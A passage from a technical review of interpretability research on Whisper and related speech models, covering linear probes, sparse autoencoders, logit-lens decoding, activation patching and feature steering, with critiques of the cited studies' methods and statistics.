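| 25 | Some fluent but wrong phrases | Accent 82.5%, gender 94.6% |
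| 27 | First repetition loops | Recording type 90.0% |
| 31–32 | Correct | Accent 78.5%, word category 85.6% |

At layer 5, the decoder usually outputs no text, but a linear probe identifies the accent more than twice as often as guessing would. So a layer can contain information even when the decoder outputs nothing from it. The probe can find this information because it learns each layer's format separately.

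The comparison is indirect for accent and gender, because a transcript does not normally mention them and even a perfect readout would leave them out. Word categories are a better match because they depend on which word the speaker said. They become detectable around layers 18 to 21, where most readouts are still empty. However, the probes used single synthetic words, while the readouts used whole passages. A stricter test would use the same recordings for both and try to predict their words from a layer whose readout is empty.

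Averaging over time may also have weakened the probes. A one-second word fills 50 of Whisper's 1,500 slices, so unless Glazer and colleagues removed the padding, about 97% of the average came from silence. Low probe accuracy in an early layer could then result as much from the averaging as from what the layer encodes.

The best layer also depends on the question. Accent recognition peaks before the last layer, where word categories are clearest. *Behind the Scenes* found emotions readable near layer 27 of large-v2. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) used Whisper's layers to predict signals from electrodes on the brain's surface while people listened to speech. Intermediate layers gave the best predictions overall. Early layers matched responses around the start of a word, and middle layers matched later responses.

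### Features from sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can find only what a researcher thought to test for. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring components of the hidden states without labels. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then reconstructs the original from that list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

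Here $\sigma$ keeps a few of the largest values and sets the others to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$. Each position in the long list is called a feature and ideally stands for a single property, such as a vowel or laughter.

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and of HuBERT, an encoder-only speech model, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which about 50 were active in a typical slice.

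If the features describe the model, a second autoencoder with different starting weights should find them again. *AudioSAE* reports that more than half reappear. For HuBERT, however, the share that reappeared ranged from 7% in layer 1 to 70% in layer 10, so the claim holds mainly for upper layers.

Many features responded to recognizable sounds. To test for speech sounds, the researchers gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the slices in which the feature was active. They counted a slice as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. In the last encoder layer of Whisper-small, 92% of slices were correct. With dozens of active features, some would match by chance, and shuffling the labels would show how many.

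Other properties were spread across many features. To remove accent information from the hidden states, the researchers had to delete about 2,000 of the 6,144 features. Removing the spoken letter "A" required deleting 1,152, which left the other vowels recognizable. A probe can combine weak evidence from many directions, which helps explain how it can identify an accent that no single feature represents.

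### Predictions in the decoder

Glazer and colleagues used the logit lens on 600 recordings in six languages to follow the decoder's predictions from layer to layer. In large-v3, the average probability of the token the model finally chose stayed low until about layer 20 of 32, then rose sharply and was high in the last three layers.

They also recorded when a token first became the top candidate. If $z_t^{l}$ contains the scores at layer $l$ for token $t$, this "saturation layer" is

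$$l_t^{*}=\min\{\,l:\arg\max z_t^{l}=\arg\max z_t^{L}\,\}$$

where $L$ is the last layer. They add that the prediction should remain stable afterwards, which the formula does not require. A token that led by accident at layer 8 and then fell behind would count under the formula but not under the description. On average, Whisper reached this point earlier than Qwen2-Audio did, although Qwen2-Audio usually gave the final token a higher probability.

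The low early probabilities may only reflect a difference in format, as in the models that Belrose and colleagues studied. High probabilities can also be misleading. In Whisper, the top candidate at layer 1 had a probability of about 1, which dropped almost to zero within the next few layers. The final token was still improbable at layer 1, so the top candidate there must have been a different token.

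From about layer 25, the top five candidates sounded more like the final token. Glazer and colleagues measured this with a phoneme error rate that halves the penalty for confusing related sounds. The change may come partly from the final token itself, which enters the top five at around the same depth and has zero error when compared with itself.

Probes found that Whisper's decoder contained information distinguishing speech from other sounds, even when the model transcribed those sounds as words. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of noise, music and other sounds, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had wrongly transcribed. A probe on the last token's hidden state separated the two groups perfectly in layers 10 to 28.

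By the last token, however, the hidden state also reflects the text that the decoder has generated. Whisper often produces stock phrases for noise, and a probe could detect those phrases without any information about the sound. Probing at the first token, before the decoder has generated any text, would avoid this.

A related probe distinguished perfect transcripts from very poor ones. Its accuracy was highest at layer 22 (93.3%), but it already reached 90.0% at layer 10. With roughly 100 test recordings, the difference is about three recordings, too few to single out layer 22.

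### Replacing activations with noise

Unlike a probe, activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the output. The researcher runs the model on one recording and saves the output of one component, such as the feed-forward step of encoder layer 12. The researcher then runs the model on another recording and replaces that component's output with the saved one. The rest of the run proceeds normally. If the transcript changes, the original transcript depended on that component.

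Glazer and colleagues write the inserted activation as a mixture:

$$\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{orig}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{ref}}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the new activation replaces the old one completely. Their reference recording was white noise.

They synthesized 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one. For example, the voice says "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 sentences, and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251. Patching then gave these results:

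| Spoken word restored | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Through an encoder component | 130 of 153 (85.0%) | 171 of 251 (68.1%) |
| Through a decoder component | 126 of 153 (82.4%) | 147 of 251 (58.6%) |
| Through either | 136 of 153 (88.9%) | 176 of 251 (70.1%) |

By these figures, 120 of Whisper's errors could be corrected in either the encoder or the decoder, 10 only in the encoder, and 6 only in the decoder. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder itself contains expectations about meaning, which can override the sound.

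The result shows that changes in the encoder can determine which of the two words the model outputs, which no probe could establish. It is weaker evidence about why. White noise may have damaged the encoder's representation of the surrounding words, leaving the decoder with less context for guessing "rice". In that case, the expectation of "rice" could still arise in the decoder.

The number of attempts is a more serious problem. Glazer and colleagues tried all the encoder and decoder components on these sentences and report no control for this. A sentence apparently counted as restored if any of them worked. The large-v3 encoder has 32 attention blocks and 32 feed-forward steps, or 64 components even without separate attention heads. Suppose that each replacement had a 3% chance of tipping the model to the other word by accident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success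 would be

$$1-(1-0.03)^{64}\approx 0.86$$

This is close to the rate they found. Real components are not independent, and 3% is only an illustration, but accidental changes could account for much of the 85.0%. Every sentence also had the wrong word before patching, so accidental changes could only help. Applying the same patches to the 547 sentences without such an error would show how often they do harm. Another check would be to choose one component using half the sentences and test it on the other half.

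The same paper's experiment on repetition is more convincing. The researchers took 102 English and Japanese recordings that made Whisper repeat itself and patched in activations from clean speech. Replacing the cross-attention output of decoder layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing only one attention head in layer 18 stopped it in 78.1% of cases. Patching the self-attention and feed-forward steps had no measurable effect.

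Patching one component ended the loop in most of the recordings, which is very unlikely to be chance, even after a search through many candidates. The failed patches elsewhere also serve as a control. But ending a loop does not guarantee a correct transcript, so it would be useful to report the word error rate after patching as well.

### Steering with sparse features

Steering pushes hidden states in a chosen direction instead of replacing them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues used it to stop Whisper from turning noise into words. They trained a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features to recognize noises that Whisper would transcribe as speech. The classifier generally performed better on features from higher encoder layers. They then raised or lowered the most informative features in the encoder and converted the result back into hidden states.

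Unlike the patching study, this one chose the strength of the change and the number of features on one set of recordings and measured the effect on another. In large-v3, steering ten features in layers 26 and 32 reduced the share of noises mistaken for speech from 86.9% to 27.3%. A simpler method, which adds the difference between two average hidden states at the last layer, reduced it only to 82.4%.

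The study counts a noise as mistaken for speech when it would pass Whisper's silence filter, so the measure depends on two internal scores rather than the transcript. A change that disables the model can therefore look successful. Steering layer 1 of Whisper-small cut the rate of these mistakes to 0.9% but raised the word error rate on English speech above 100%.

The better settings also made transcription less accurate. In large-v3, steering both layers raised the word error rate on clean English recordings from 2.1% to 3.7%. For one Chinese collection, the share of wrong characters rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. The autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech, and passing the hidden states through it made Chinese transcripts worse even without steering.

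The paper compares its method, steering the encoder, with Calm-Whisper, which disables a few attention heads in the decoder. On a collection of city noises, disabling those heads reduced the rate of errors from 96.0% to 24.1%, and training them further reduced it to 15.5%. Steering the encoder reduced it to 19.9%. Since changes to either the encoder or the decoder suppress the errors, an intervention may work somewhere other than where the errors begin.
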